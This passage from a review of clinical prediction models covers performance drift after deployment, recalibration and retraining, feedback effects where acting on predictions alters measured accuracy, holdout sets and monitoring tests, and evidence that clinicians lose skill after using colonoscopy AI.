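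Kopanitsa concludes that calibration usually fails before discrimination. Systems A, B and C fit this pattern, but D fits it poorly. D's AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest drop of the four, while its calibration slope declined the least. A hospital that tracked only calibration could have underestimated how much D's performance had declined.

Part of the decline seems to have happened as soon as the systems moved to live data, with a slower decline afterwards. Across the four systems, the average slope was 0.08 below its earlier value in the first three months of use, 0.11 below in the first six and 0.14 below in the first nine. A steady decline from the earlier value would have made the six-month shortfall about twice the three-month one. An immediate drop would also match the losses that van der Vegt and colleagues found when deterioration models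 moved from stored data to silent mode.

### Missing data, late data and changing patients

Kopanitsa then looked for changes that accompanied the falling slopes. Missing inputs had the strongest association, and months with more of them had lower slopes. The standardised coefficients, where 0 means no association, ran from −0.21 in system D to −0.42 in system A. Late data had a clear association in every system except C. The coefficients for changes in patients' demographics were between −0.03 and −0.06, and chance could explain all of them.

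In systems A and B, the models increasingly ran without recent vital signs, blood results that were still pending, and parts of the record that staff had not yet completed. These inputs are the most likely to show that a patient's condition has changed in the past few hours. Missing data increased less in systems C and D, where laboratory results were delayed and scan measurements were incomplete.

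This is weak evidence that missing data caused the decline. Each system provides at most 24 monthly observations, and any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will appear linked. Kopanitsa's main analysis, which pooled all four systems, did account for the passage of time, and the association with missing data persisted when Kopanitsa left out each system in turn. But a third factor, such as a reorganisation of the wards, could have affected both the records and the patients' care.

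The comparison with demographics is also weak because the patients may have changed too little to show how much demographics matter. The share of patients with the outcome varied by no more than 0.6 percentage points in any of the four systems. Changes in patients might matter a great deal at a hospital that merged with another or opened a new specialist unit.

The study was retrospective and covered one organisation. Kopanitsa kept the systems anonymous, so outsiders cannot trace the missing data to a particular software update or staffing change. The analysis measured predictions, not patients' health, so it doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. In systems A and B, some of the apparent loss of accuracy could reflect alerts that led to successful treatment.

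### What a slope of 0.71 does to a stated risk

The intercept and slope convert a stated risk into the risk that patients actually face. The calculation uses log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds, written logit(p), are the natural logarithm of that figure. If Kopanitsa estimated the two numbers together, system A's later results mean:

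logit(observed risk) = −0.36 + 0.71 × logit(stated risk)

A stated risk of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39. Multiplying by 0.71 gives 0.98, and subtracting 0.36 leaves 0.62, which is odds of about 1.87 to 1, or a risk of 65%. Other stated risks convert in the same way.

| Stated risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|
| 80% | 65% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 22% | 22% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 5% | 8% |

Stated risks above about 22% are too high, and those below it are too low. The practical effect depends on the stated risk at which staff act. The model is accurate for a team that reviews patients at 22%, but a team that waits for 50% would be reviewing patients whose actual risk is 41%. The errors at the low end may matter more. Only about 9% of system A's patients went to intensive care, so most stated risks were probably below 22%, which would falsely reassure staff about most patients.

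The conversion assumes that the two numbers were estimated together. *Perioperative risk scores* describes a separate measure, calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average stated risk with the overall rate of the outcome. Kopanitsa does not specify which kind of intercept the study used. If −0.36 is calibration-in-the-large, system A's stated risks were too high on average, and the ward's main problem would be unnecessary alerts instead of false reassurance. A hospital would need to plot stated against observed risks to know which problem it had.

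### Other models followed over several years

Longer studies of simpler models have also found that calibration worsens while ranking holds steady. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes one by Davis and colleagues, who built models of kidney injury in hospital from 2003 data at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk. Over that time, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and patients became older and more likely to have a history of cancer or diabetes.

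EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. This is what one would expect if surgeons were operating on frailer patients with better results. Surgeons who quoted the score to patients in 2011 would have overstated the risk of death almost threefold on average.

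Other models' accuracy has been more stable. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested models that predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, the company that developed the models. The team trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital on older records, then tested it on records from 2018 to 2021 at a community hospital and from 2019 to 2021 at a heart and diabetes centre. None of the six models had a significant change in AUROC from year to year, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

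The sepsis model at the community hospital still flagged more patients, rising from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although about 1.7% had sepsis in both years. Even if the model had caught every case, the share of correct alerts would have fallen from 14% to just under 10%. Alerts probably rose because patients' records contained more observations each year, and more observations could raise the model's estimate of a patient's risk. Records also grew longer at the heart centre, but alert rates there stayed level.

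Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no significant loss of clinical usefulness, measured as net benefit. Net benefit counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones, with each false alert scaled down according to the threshold. At the community hospital's sepsis threshold of 2.67%, one correct alert counts as much as about 36 false ones. The extra 53 alerts per 1,000 patients therefore offset at most one or two correct alerts and hardly change net benefit. The nurses who answer the alerts might weigh them differently.

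AI tools that read medical images can have the same problem with thresholds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammogram-reading software at 12 London screening sites in 2023 without letting its output affect care. The researchers had set its threshold using images from 2016. At the two screening services that ran the sites, the software would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so it still ranked the mammograms well, but a given score no longer indicated the same likelihood of cancer as in 2016. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The rate at the second service was still about twice that of the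 first human reader.

### What separates stable models from decaying ones

The clearest difference between models that stay accurate and those that lose accuracy is whether the data they rely on are still recorded. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) worked with six medical datasets. They trained models on the records available by each past date, as a hospital could have done, and tested them on every later period. Models that predicted death in intensive care, death on the liver transplant waiting list or findings on chest X-rays had fairly stable AUROCs. For models that predicted five-year survival from lung cancer, AUROCs fell sharply around 2003, when the US cancer registry removed fields the models relied on, which recorded how far a tumour had spread.

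Zhou and colleagues measured ranking but did not measure calibration. The intensive care and X-ray records gave dates only to within three years, which could make a sudden drop look gradual.

How a hospital defines the outcome may also affect drift. In the German study, calibration drifted for sepsis and delirium but not for acute kidney injury. The researchers had identified sepsis and delirium from billing codes assigned at discharge, and kidney injury from laboratory values. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues hypothesize that this explains the difference, because coding habits can change even when patients do not, while laboratory criteria are more stable. They ruled out two other explanations, since giving the kidney model less data or making kidney injury rarer did not produce the same drift.

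A model's accuracy can also decline with time. Guan and colleagues describe a study of four models that predicted death in hospital from 1.83 million discharge records in Maryland. The models stayed effective for more than a year after training, then declined gradually over the rest of the two and a half years studied. In heart surgery, where techniques and patients both changed, the performance of five machine-learning models tested on UK records from 2012 to 2019 clearly declined. A year of stable results is therefore reassuring about the next few months but weak evidence of how a model will perform in its fifth year.

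Part of the difference between studies may come from how researchers obtained the inputs. Kopanitsa used the data each system had when it made its prediction, including any gaps. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues judged predictions at the end of each hospital stay, when the record was complete. Completed records include blood results that arrived late, so a model tested on them may look more stable than it would in use. Studies that run models on old data can show the effects of new treatments and changing patients, but they tend to miss failures in the live data supply.

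A postoperative mortality model at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) lost accuracy from the start because of limits on the live data it could use. Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*, ran it on surgical inpatients from May 2021 to December 2023. The original version had 58 inputs and an AUROC of 0.925, while the live version had 32 inputs and an AUROC of about 0.87. Each input needed its own connection to a real-time database with limited capacity, and some, such as the procedure code, did not exist until after the operation.

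Wingert and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the missing inputs and a different group of patients, and little to drift. The original test included outpatients and a second hospital, while the live model covered only inpatients at the larger hospital, who were sicker. Their explanation is plausible, but a single AUROC for the whole live period would not show a slow decline within it. Comparing a live model's accuracy with its published accuracy also mixes the effect of installing the model with the effect of time. To isolate drift, a hospital needs to measure the installed model's accuracy soon after launch and compare later results with that figure.

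### What recalibration and retraining restore

The simplest repair is to move the alert threshold, as Kelly and colleagues did. This controls the number of alerts but leaves the stated risks wrong. Recalibration corrects the risks with a formula like the one for system A, so that a stated risk of 80% becomes 65%. The team estimates the formula's two numbers from recent patients whose outcomes are known.

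Recalibration of this kind cannot improve the AUROC, because it leaves patients in the same order. System A's risk estimates would be accurate again, but its AUROC would still be 0.78, not 0.82. To recover the lost AUROC, the hospital would have to retrain the model or repair its data supply. If the cause is a slow laboratory feed, fixing the feed is better, because a model retrained on incomplete records would still have to predict without the missing results.

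The German models show that recalibration can work well when a model already ranks patients accurately by risk. Their developers trained them on records with one patient who had the condition for every five who did not, but only about 2% of patients had sepsis or delirium, so the first predictions were too high. A correction with two parameters, fitted to a separate set of patients, brought the predictions close to the observed rates. More complex updates do not always add much. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a model that helps diagnose heart attacks, cites a comparison of ways to update EuroSCORE in which many methods gave similar improvements.

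Retraining can help when the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed, but the team must decide how far back the training data should go. Zhou and colleagues compared models trained on all past records with models trained only on the last four years, or on the last four months for COVID-19. Training on the full history was generally more reliable. In the lung cancer data, it protected models from the loss of the tumour fields, because they had learned from older records to predict without those fields. The exception was a national set of 941,140 patients in hospital with COVID-19, where the disease and its treatment were changing quickly and recent data gave better results.

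The type of model also affects how soon it needs replacing. Neural networks and boosted decision trees (which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules) were at first better than logistic regression, a much simpler method, at predicting survival from colon and lung cancer. After about four years without retraining, logistic regression was better. On the COVID-19 data, the complex models' advantage lasted seven months. A short test would have favoured them in all three cases, although a hospital that retrained every year might still have done better with them.

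Retraining a model on new records can make it less accurate on rare diseases or small groups of patients, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Recent data for retraining may also be unavailable, since five-year survival cannot yet be measured for patients diagnosed last year.

Regulators have started to plan for updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it may modify a model, test each change and reverse any that makes performance worse. Rotalinti and colleagues propose matching the response to the speed and size of the drift. A sudden, large change in a diagnostic tool might justify suspending it, while a small change over several years could wait for a scheduled recalibration. Updating and recalibrating a model both assume that the new records show what would have happened to patients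 without the model's warnings. This assumption fails if clinicians acted on those warnings and prevented some of the outcomes.

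## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome it predicted

Hospitals install deterioration models so that staff can prevent some of the deteriorations the models predict. When staff succeed, an analyst who later compares predictions with outcomes counts the alert as a false alarm. Performative prediction is computer scientists' term for a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts. Unlike ordinary drift, this effect comes from using the model. It can make an accurate model look inaccurate, or make a model look accurate even though it harms patients.

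### How successful treatment lowers measured accuracy

Another invented hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate under usual care. Its model flags 200 patients, including 70 of those 100. Because of the alerts, doctors treat more of the flagged patients and prevent half of the 70 deteriorations. The table compares the model's accuracy under usual care with the accuracy an analyst would measure after deployment. For the last two rows, the model gives every flagged patient a 35% risk and everyone else a 3.75% risk.

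| | Usual care | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among the 200 flagged patients | 70 | 35 |
| Deteriorations among the 800 other patients | 30 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 54% |
| Specificity | 86% | 82% |
| PPV | 35% | 17.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 96% | 96% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The model has not changed, but almost every measure is worse. Sensitivity is now 35 of 65 and positive predictive value is 35 of 200. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't deteriorate, is still 770 of 800 because the alerts did not affect those patients' care.

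An analyst would probably interpret the slope of 0.65 as drift. Successful alerts alone could in principle cause a decline as large as those in Kopanitsa's intensive care and sepsis systems.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect on a published model that uses electronic patient records. For patients who had an alert but no treatment, the simulation added a treatment with a set probability, then removed any bad outcome with another set probability. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model usually ranked patients with the outcome below those without it. This happened because the simulated treatment had removed the outcome from the patients at highest risk.

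In a real hospital, the two explanations are hard to separate. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* describes a deployed tool that predicts when inpatients will go home. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, was 9% lower in live use than before deployment and stayed at about 44% from January 2023 to April 2024. The researchers suggested that differences between the live and training databases contributed to the drop, and that changes in clinical workflow might have as well.

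Retraining on these records can undo the benefit. Suppose the invented hospital sends alerts for patients with a predicted risk of 20% or more. If it recalibrates the model on last year's outcomes, the flagged patients' predicted risk drops from 35% to 17.5% and their alerts stop. Doctors go back to usual care, and the number of these patients who deteriorate rises back to 70.

With repeated retraining, a model's risk score might settle at the wrong value. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and whose doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score could settle at about 30%. The patient would then receive milder treatment than a 50% risk calls for, and the score would appear correct because it matched the outcomes.

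*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) recommends recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If they usually follow it and measured accuracy is poor, treatment prompted by the model may be preventing the outcomes it predicts. But the same pattern would appear if the model were inaccurate and staff were treating patients unnecessarily, so a hospital needs more evidence to know which is happening.

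### Recovering the original accuracy

Ansari and colleagues derived a correction that estimates how many outcomes the model prevented and adds them back. Let D be deterioration and A an alert. CE, the causal effect of the model, is the risk of deterioration with the model minus the risk without it. In the invented hospital, the risk is 6.5% with the model and 10% without it, so CE is −0.035. A real hospital cannot observe the 10% and has to estimate CE another way.

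Suppose for now that the hospital knows CE. The overall risk without the model is P(D) − CE. If the model influences care only through its alerts, patients without an alert have the same outcomes as they would have had without the model. Subtracting their deteriorations from the total leaves the deteriorations that flagged patients would have had:

PPV = [P(D) − CE − P(D | no alert) × P(no alert)] ÷ P(A)

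This simplifies to:

PPV = P(D | A) − CE ÷ P(A)

Sensitivity is 1 minus the share of deteriorations that the model missed:

Sensitivity = 1 − P(D | no alert) × P(no alert) ÷ [P(D) − CE]

To estimate CE, Ansari and colleagues sort patients into four groups by whether they would be treated if the model were used and if it were not. Patients who would be treated in both cases, or in neither, have the same outcome either way, so the model changes outcomes only for those who gain or lose treatment because of it. CE is therefore the effect of treatment on the patients who gain it, minus its effect on those who lose it, with each effect multiplied by that group's share of all patients.

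A hospital cannot tell which patients gained or lost treatment, because it sees each patient's care only with the model or only without it. However, adding the patients who would receive treatment either way to both sides of the subtraction leaves the result unchanged. The formula then uses only quantities that the hospital can estimate:

CE = (average effect on patients treated after deployment × share treated after) − (average effect on patients treated before deployment × share treated before)

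In the invented hospital, suppose doctors used to treat 100 patients in every 1,000 and lowered their risk by an average of 20 percentage points. They now treat 250, made up of all 200 flagged patients and 50 others, and lower their risk by an average of 22 points. Treatment used to prevent 20 deteriorations and now prevents 55, so:

CE = (−0.22 × 0.25) − (−0.20 × 0.10) = −0.035

PPV = 0.175 + 0.035 ÷ 0.20 = 0.35

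Sensitivity = 1 − 0.030 ÷ (0.065 + 0.035) = 0.70

The correction recovers the original 70% and 35%. Repeating the calculation at every possible alert threshold gives a corrected AUROC. In a simulation with 100 clinicians and a million patients, when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was about 40% too low and the uncorrected PPV about 65% too low. The corrected values stayed close to the true ones.

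The method depends on three main assumptions:

- **The hospital knows the treatment's effect.** Most hospitals would have to estimate it from their own records, where doctors tend to treat the sickest patients and treatment can therefore look less effective than it is. If the invented hospital underestimated the effect by 4 percentage points both before and after deployment, the corrected PPV would be 32%. The error grows with the number of extra treatments per alert. It almost disappears when capacity is fixed, as with transfers to a full intensive care unit, because the model then changes who receives treatment but not how many people do.
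- **The model influences care only through alerts.** This fails if doctors can also see the risk score itself. It also fails if nurses check a patient less often because no alert has appeared, which would change outcomes in the group that the calculation assumes is unaffected.
- **Each patient has one prediction and a yes-or-no outcome.** Many deterioration models update their predictions throughout a hospital stay, so the method does not cover them in its present form.

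If another change at the hospital, such as a new blood test, also prompts doctors to treat more patients, Ansari and colleagues estimate the risk of unflagged patients from records made before deployment. This correction would miss any change in those patients' risk after deployment.

### How a harmful model can stay accurate

Doctors also use predictions to decide who should go without treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to reduce overtreatment with palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour has grown, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients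 who would benefit most no longer get it.

In a hypothetical example, the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survived six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow group still survive, but only 20 of the fast group do. Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the policy has widened the survival gap between the groups and the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better.

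Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same and only one group's treatment changes, so any change in the AUROC must come from that group's outcomes. Knowing this, we can tell from a rise or fall in the AUROC whether the policy helped or harmed.

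| What the model predicts | Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome, such as survival | Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
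| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the top row. The bottom row describes a typical warning system for a new treatment, where a falling AUROC is a good sign because high-risk patients now do better and their outcomes are closer to those of other patients.

If a treatment helps both low-risk and high-risk patients, reserving it for those with a good predicted outcome cannot lower the model's AUROC, and giving it only to high-risk patients always lowers it. Both results hold however accurate the model was on past records, so good external validation does not protect against a harmful policy. In numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects.

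Few hospitals could apply the table directly, because doctors have usually treated some patients and not others before a model arrives, and most models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging past deployments that had no proper evaluation, and don't recommend it for evaluating new models. Their definition of harm counts only the predicted outcome, so it ignores the side effects that patients avoid by going without radiotherapy.

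Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. Stable calibration is therefore weak evidence of success for a model that guides treatment. The invented hospital's slope fell to 0.65 because its alerts worked. This proof doesn't apply to a model that staff use only for planning, such as estimating how many beds the hospital will need, because those predictions don't have to change anyone's outcome.

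Retraining can make a harmful prediction more extreme. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that helps decide which patients with severe lung failure receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The centre doesn't offer ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't receive ECMO and die. When the centre retrains the model on those deaths, the prediction falls to 0%. Even if ECMO improved greatly in the meantime, the centre would have no data from treated transplant patients to show it.

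The radiotherapy and ECMO examples are hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid treatment they expect to be futile in patients with a poor outlook.

### Withholding the output from some patients

The most direct remedy is a holdout set, a random group of patients whose predictions the hospital computes but does not show to clinicians. The hospital can use their outcomes to measure the model's accuracy under usual care. Suppose the invented hospital admits 20,000 patients a year and withholds the alerts for 2,000 of them. About 200 would deteriorate, and the model would flag 140 of those, for a measured sensitivity of 70% (95% interval about 64% to 76%). The hospital could also measure the model's benefit by comparing the 10% deterioration rate in the holdout set with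 the 6.5% rate among other patients. But withholding the alerts would lead to about 70 deteriorations that doctors could have prevented.

A hospital that has run a randomised trial already has a group of patients who received no intervention. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) proposes also using the treated patients, reweighted to resemble that group, because simply pooling the two groups would bias the result.

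*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main objection to hold-out sets. If the model helps, the patients in the hold-out set receive worse care for the benefit of others, usually without having agreed to it. Asking for consent would bias the results, because volunteers differ from other patients. Researchers usually justify randomised trials by saying that doctors don't yet know which option is better. That justification holds when a model is new, but not once a trial has shown that it works.

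Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that giving the model's output for every patient can do more harm than withholding it for some. Drift makes a model that nobody updates less accurate for everyone, and retraining it on outcomes that its use has changed can be worse still. A holdout set limits the harm to the small group whose output is withheld. The team calculated the best holdout size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that doctors can often prevent with aspirin. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, it was about 10,000 women, or 2.6%.

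Health systems serving smaller populations would have to withhold the score from a larger share of patients. Under the assumptions of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. If that held at a smaller scale, a hospital network with 4,000 pregnancies would need to withhold the score from about 1,000 women, a quarter of the total.

Their reply is more convincing for slow outcomes than for emergencies. Chislett and colleagues compare SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year, with a sepsis alert that updates every 15 minutes. A family doctor considers many things besides the SPARRA score and has time to act, so withholding it probably does little harm. Withholding a sepsis alert could lead to a death within hours, and Chislett and colleagues consider that unacceptable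 even with consent. But a missing prediction and an inaccurate one would do the most harm to the same patients.

Hospitals could also withhold the output from whole clinics or wards. Doctors would not have to treat some of their own patients differently from others, but patients' care would depend on where they live.

### Tests designed to detect change

Cumulative-sum tests do not require withholding predictions or treatment. They add up the differences between observed and expected outcomes as patients arrive, and raise an alarm when the total passes a set limit. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) designed a version that uses only patients who did not receive the extra treatment, since it could not have altered their outcomes. The test checks whether these patients' actual risk has changed at each level of predicted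 risk.

The method works under either of two conditions. The first is that the prediction and other recorded information explain why doctors treated some patients and not others. The second is that any bias from doctors using unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, stays constant over time. Suppose untreated patients with a predicted risk of 35% deteriorate only 25% of the time because doctors treat those who look sickest. If that 10-point bias stays constant and the untreated rate later rises to 32%, the test can still detect the seven-point rise.

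The test is weakest when doctors trust the model most. In the invented hospital, doctors treat every flagged patient, so none remain untreated to provide evidence. In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that heavy reliance on the model greatly delayed detection of a change that mainly affected high-risk patients, but made little difference when low-risk patients changed as much.

They also replayed past data from 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco, to test a model of nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained the model on records up to May 2019 and started the test in December 2019. The test raised an alarm in late 2020, after its running total had begun to climb in May 2020. The alarm might have reflected new drug practices, a different mix of patients during the pandemic or the effects of COVID-19 itself, but the test could not distinguish between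 these causes. The researchers had also set the test to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could respond to the prediction by booking a follow-up appointment. An ordinary monitoring test that ignored the appointments' effect on outcomes was the fastest to raise an alarm when risk changed for all patients, partly because positive predictive value had already dropped when doctors started acting on predictions. In other scenarios, it was among the slowest.

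Feng and colleagues compared the ordinary test with six adjusted ones, which checked average predictive values, predictive values within subgroups, or whether predictions were too extreme. Each check had one version for data from ordinary care and another for data in which researchers randomised the appointments. The checks for extreme predictions were consistently the best at detecting a change. Randomising the appointments helped in some scenarios and slowed detection in others. They therefore considered it reasonable to use the check for extreme predictions on data from ordinary care, if the records include every factor that influenced both doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes.

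Ansari and colleagues criticise these tests for showing only that accuracy has changed, not by how much. Their own correction gives the size of the change but needs an estimate of the treatment's effect. A hospital could use a cumulative-sum test as a first warning and then apply the correction to judge whether the change is large enough to matter.

### Tracking patient outcomes, and what researchers have tried in live care

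A hospital could check whether patients do better with the model instead of trying to measure its accuracy. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the model's effect from other changes, and a disappointing result doesn't show that the model is inaccurate, since clinicians may have ignored it or had no effective treatment to offer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers get the model and others don't. Such a trial would have shown that the radiotherapy policy was harmful, because more patients would have died when their doctors used the model. But a trial can take years, as Balcarcel and colleagues point out, and the model may be out of date by then.

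Researchers have already randomised access to prediction tools in live care. Chislett and colleagues describe a trial in Welsh primary care that used a randomised, staggered order to introduce a model that predicts emergency admissions. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent alert in the patient record at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The alert randomises people with a positive antinuclear antibody test, a possible sign of autoimmune disease, in a study that will test whether a risk model shortens the time to diagnosis.

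*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes two live studies of one model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The cluster-randomised trial and the later before-and-after study produced very different results. The tool only assisted anaesthetists in the trial but gave them explicit direction in the later study. Because both the tool and the study design changed, comparing the results cannot show how much the design mattered.

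NYU Langone Health in New York already randomises alerts routinely, using rapid trials that Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues built into the patient record (*Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, 2021). In one series of tests, staff revised a flu vaccination alert and cut the number of alerts from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day without reducing vaccination orders, according to *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials*. These tests compare versions of an alert, so they don't measure a model's accuracy, but a hospital could use the same system to hide a model's output from a random group.

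Methods designed to correct for a model's influence have had much less real-world testing. Ansari and colleagues' correction, the readmission tests and the pre-eclampsia holdout have been tested only in simulations, while the nausea test has also been tested by replaying past records. The 2025 study at Penda Health came close to a live holdout, because AI Consult ran silently for the comparison group. A hospital could check a risk model's accuracy the same way for as long as it was willing to withhold the model's output.

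## How clinicians' skills and responses change with use

Withholding a tool's output can also show how its users have changed. Clinicians may learn from an AI tool, lose some of their skill at working without it, tire of its alerts or stop using it. A trial lasting a few weeks cannot separate these effects, because it usually reports only the difference between results with and without the tool.

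In the first month, doctors at a hypothetical colonoscopy unit find at least one adenoma in 40% of patients assigned to polyp-detection software and 30% of patients examined without it. The table shows four ways these figures could look two years later.

| | Detection with the software | Detection without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Doctors learn from the software | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
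| Doctors lose unaided skill | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Doctors tire of the alerts | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| Doctors often leave the software off | 35% | 30% | 5 points |

When doctors learn from the software, the difference between their performance with and without it shrinks, so the software seems to have got worse. The difference also shrinks when doctors tire of the software or stop using it. When doctors lose skill, the difference grows and the software seems to have improved, even though no patients get better care and some get worse care.

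To detect learning or loss of skill, researchers must measure how clinicians perform without the tool, before and after a period of using it. They must also compare them with clinicians who never had the tool, because people improve with practice and patients change. With alert fatigue, clinicians would act on a smaller share of correct alerts as the alerts accumulate. With disuse, the software's log would show clinicians turning it on in a smaller share of suitable cases.

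Colonoscopy has the richest evidence on these questions, where units regularly measure each doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) and can switch the software off for a day without disrupting anything else.

### A fall in unaided detection in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked back at unaided diagnostic colonoscopies from the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres installed polyp-detection software in late 2021. The centres installed it for a randomised trial that switched the software on or off by date, so the same doctors continued to do some colonoscopies unaided. The study left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

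The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per colonoscopy.

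Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly use the software become less motivated and less focused when working without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the software was on.

If using the software makes doctors worse at detecting adenomas without it, randomised trials may exaggerate its benefit, because the unaided rate they use for comparison has fallen. In the three months after installation, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3% with the software and 22.4% without it, a difference of about three percentage points. Both rates were below the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved before the software arrived.

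### Other explanations for the fall

The patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists for diagnostic colonoscopy. The number of diagnostic procedures rose from 795 before the AI was installed to 1,382 afterwards, and the median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59. The adjustment for age used only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. However, a larger share of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and this should have raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR).

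The adenoma detection rate (ADR) on days with the software also suggests that something besides unaided skill changed. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such software raised the ADR by about eight percentage points. If the Polish doctors and patients had stayed the same, the ADR with the software should have been around 36%, but it was 25.3%. Patients with fewer adenomas would explain the shortfall, as would doctors who had started to look less carefully with or without the software, and the data cannot distinguish between the two.

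The size of the fall varied widely between centres. The ADR fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres that had started highest, at 39.7% and 29.4%. At the other two, which started at 22.9% and 21.7%, it fell by 3.8 and 0.8 points. UCSF CODEX's commentary *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. But regression to the mean, a possibility Budzyń and colleagues raise, would produce the same pattern. A centre with an unusually high rate over three months was probably partly lucky, and its rate will tend to be lower over the next three. This could explain why the ADR fell most at the centres that started highest, but it would explain a fall across all four only if the first three months were lucky overall.

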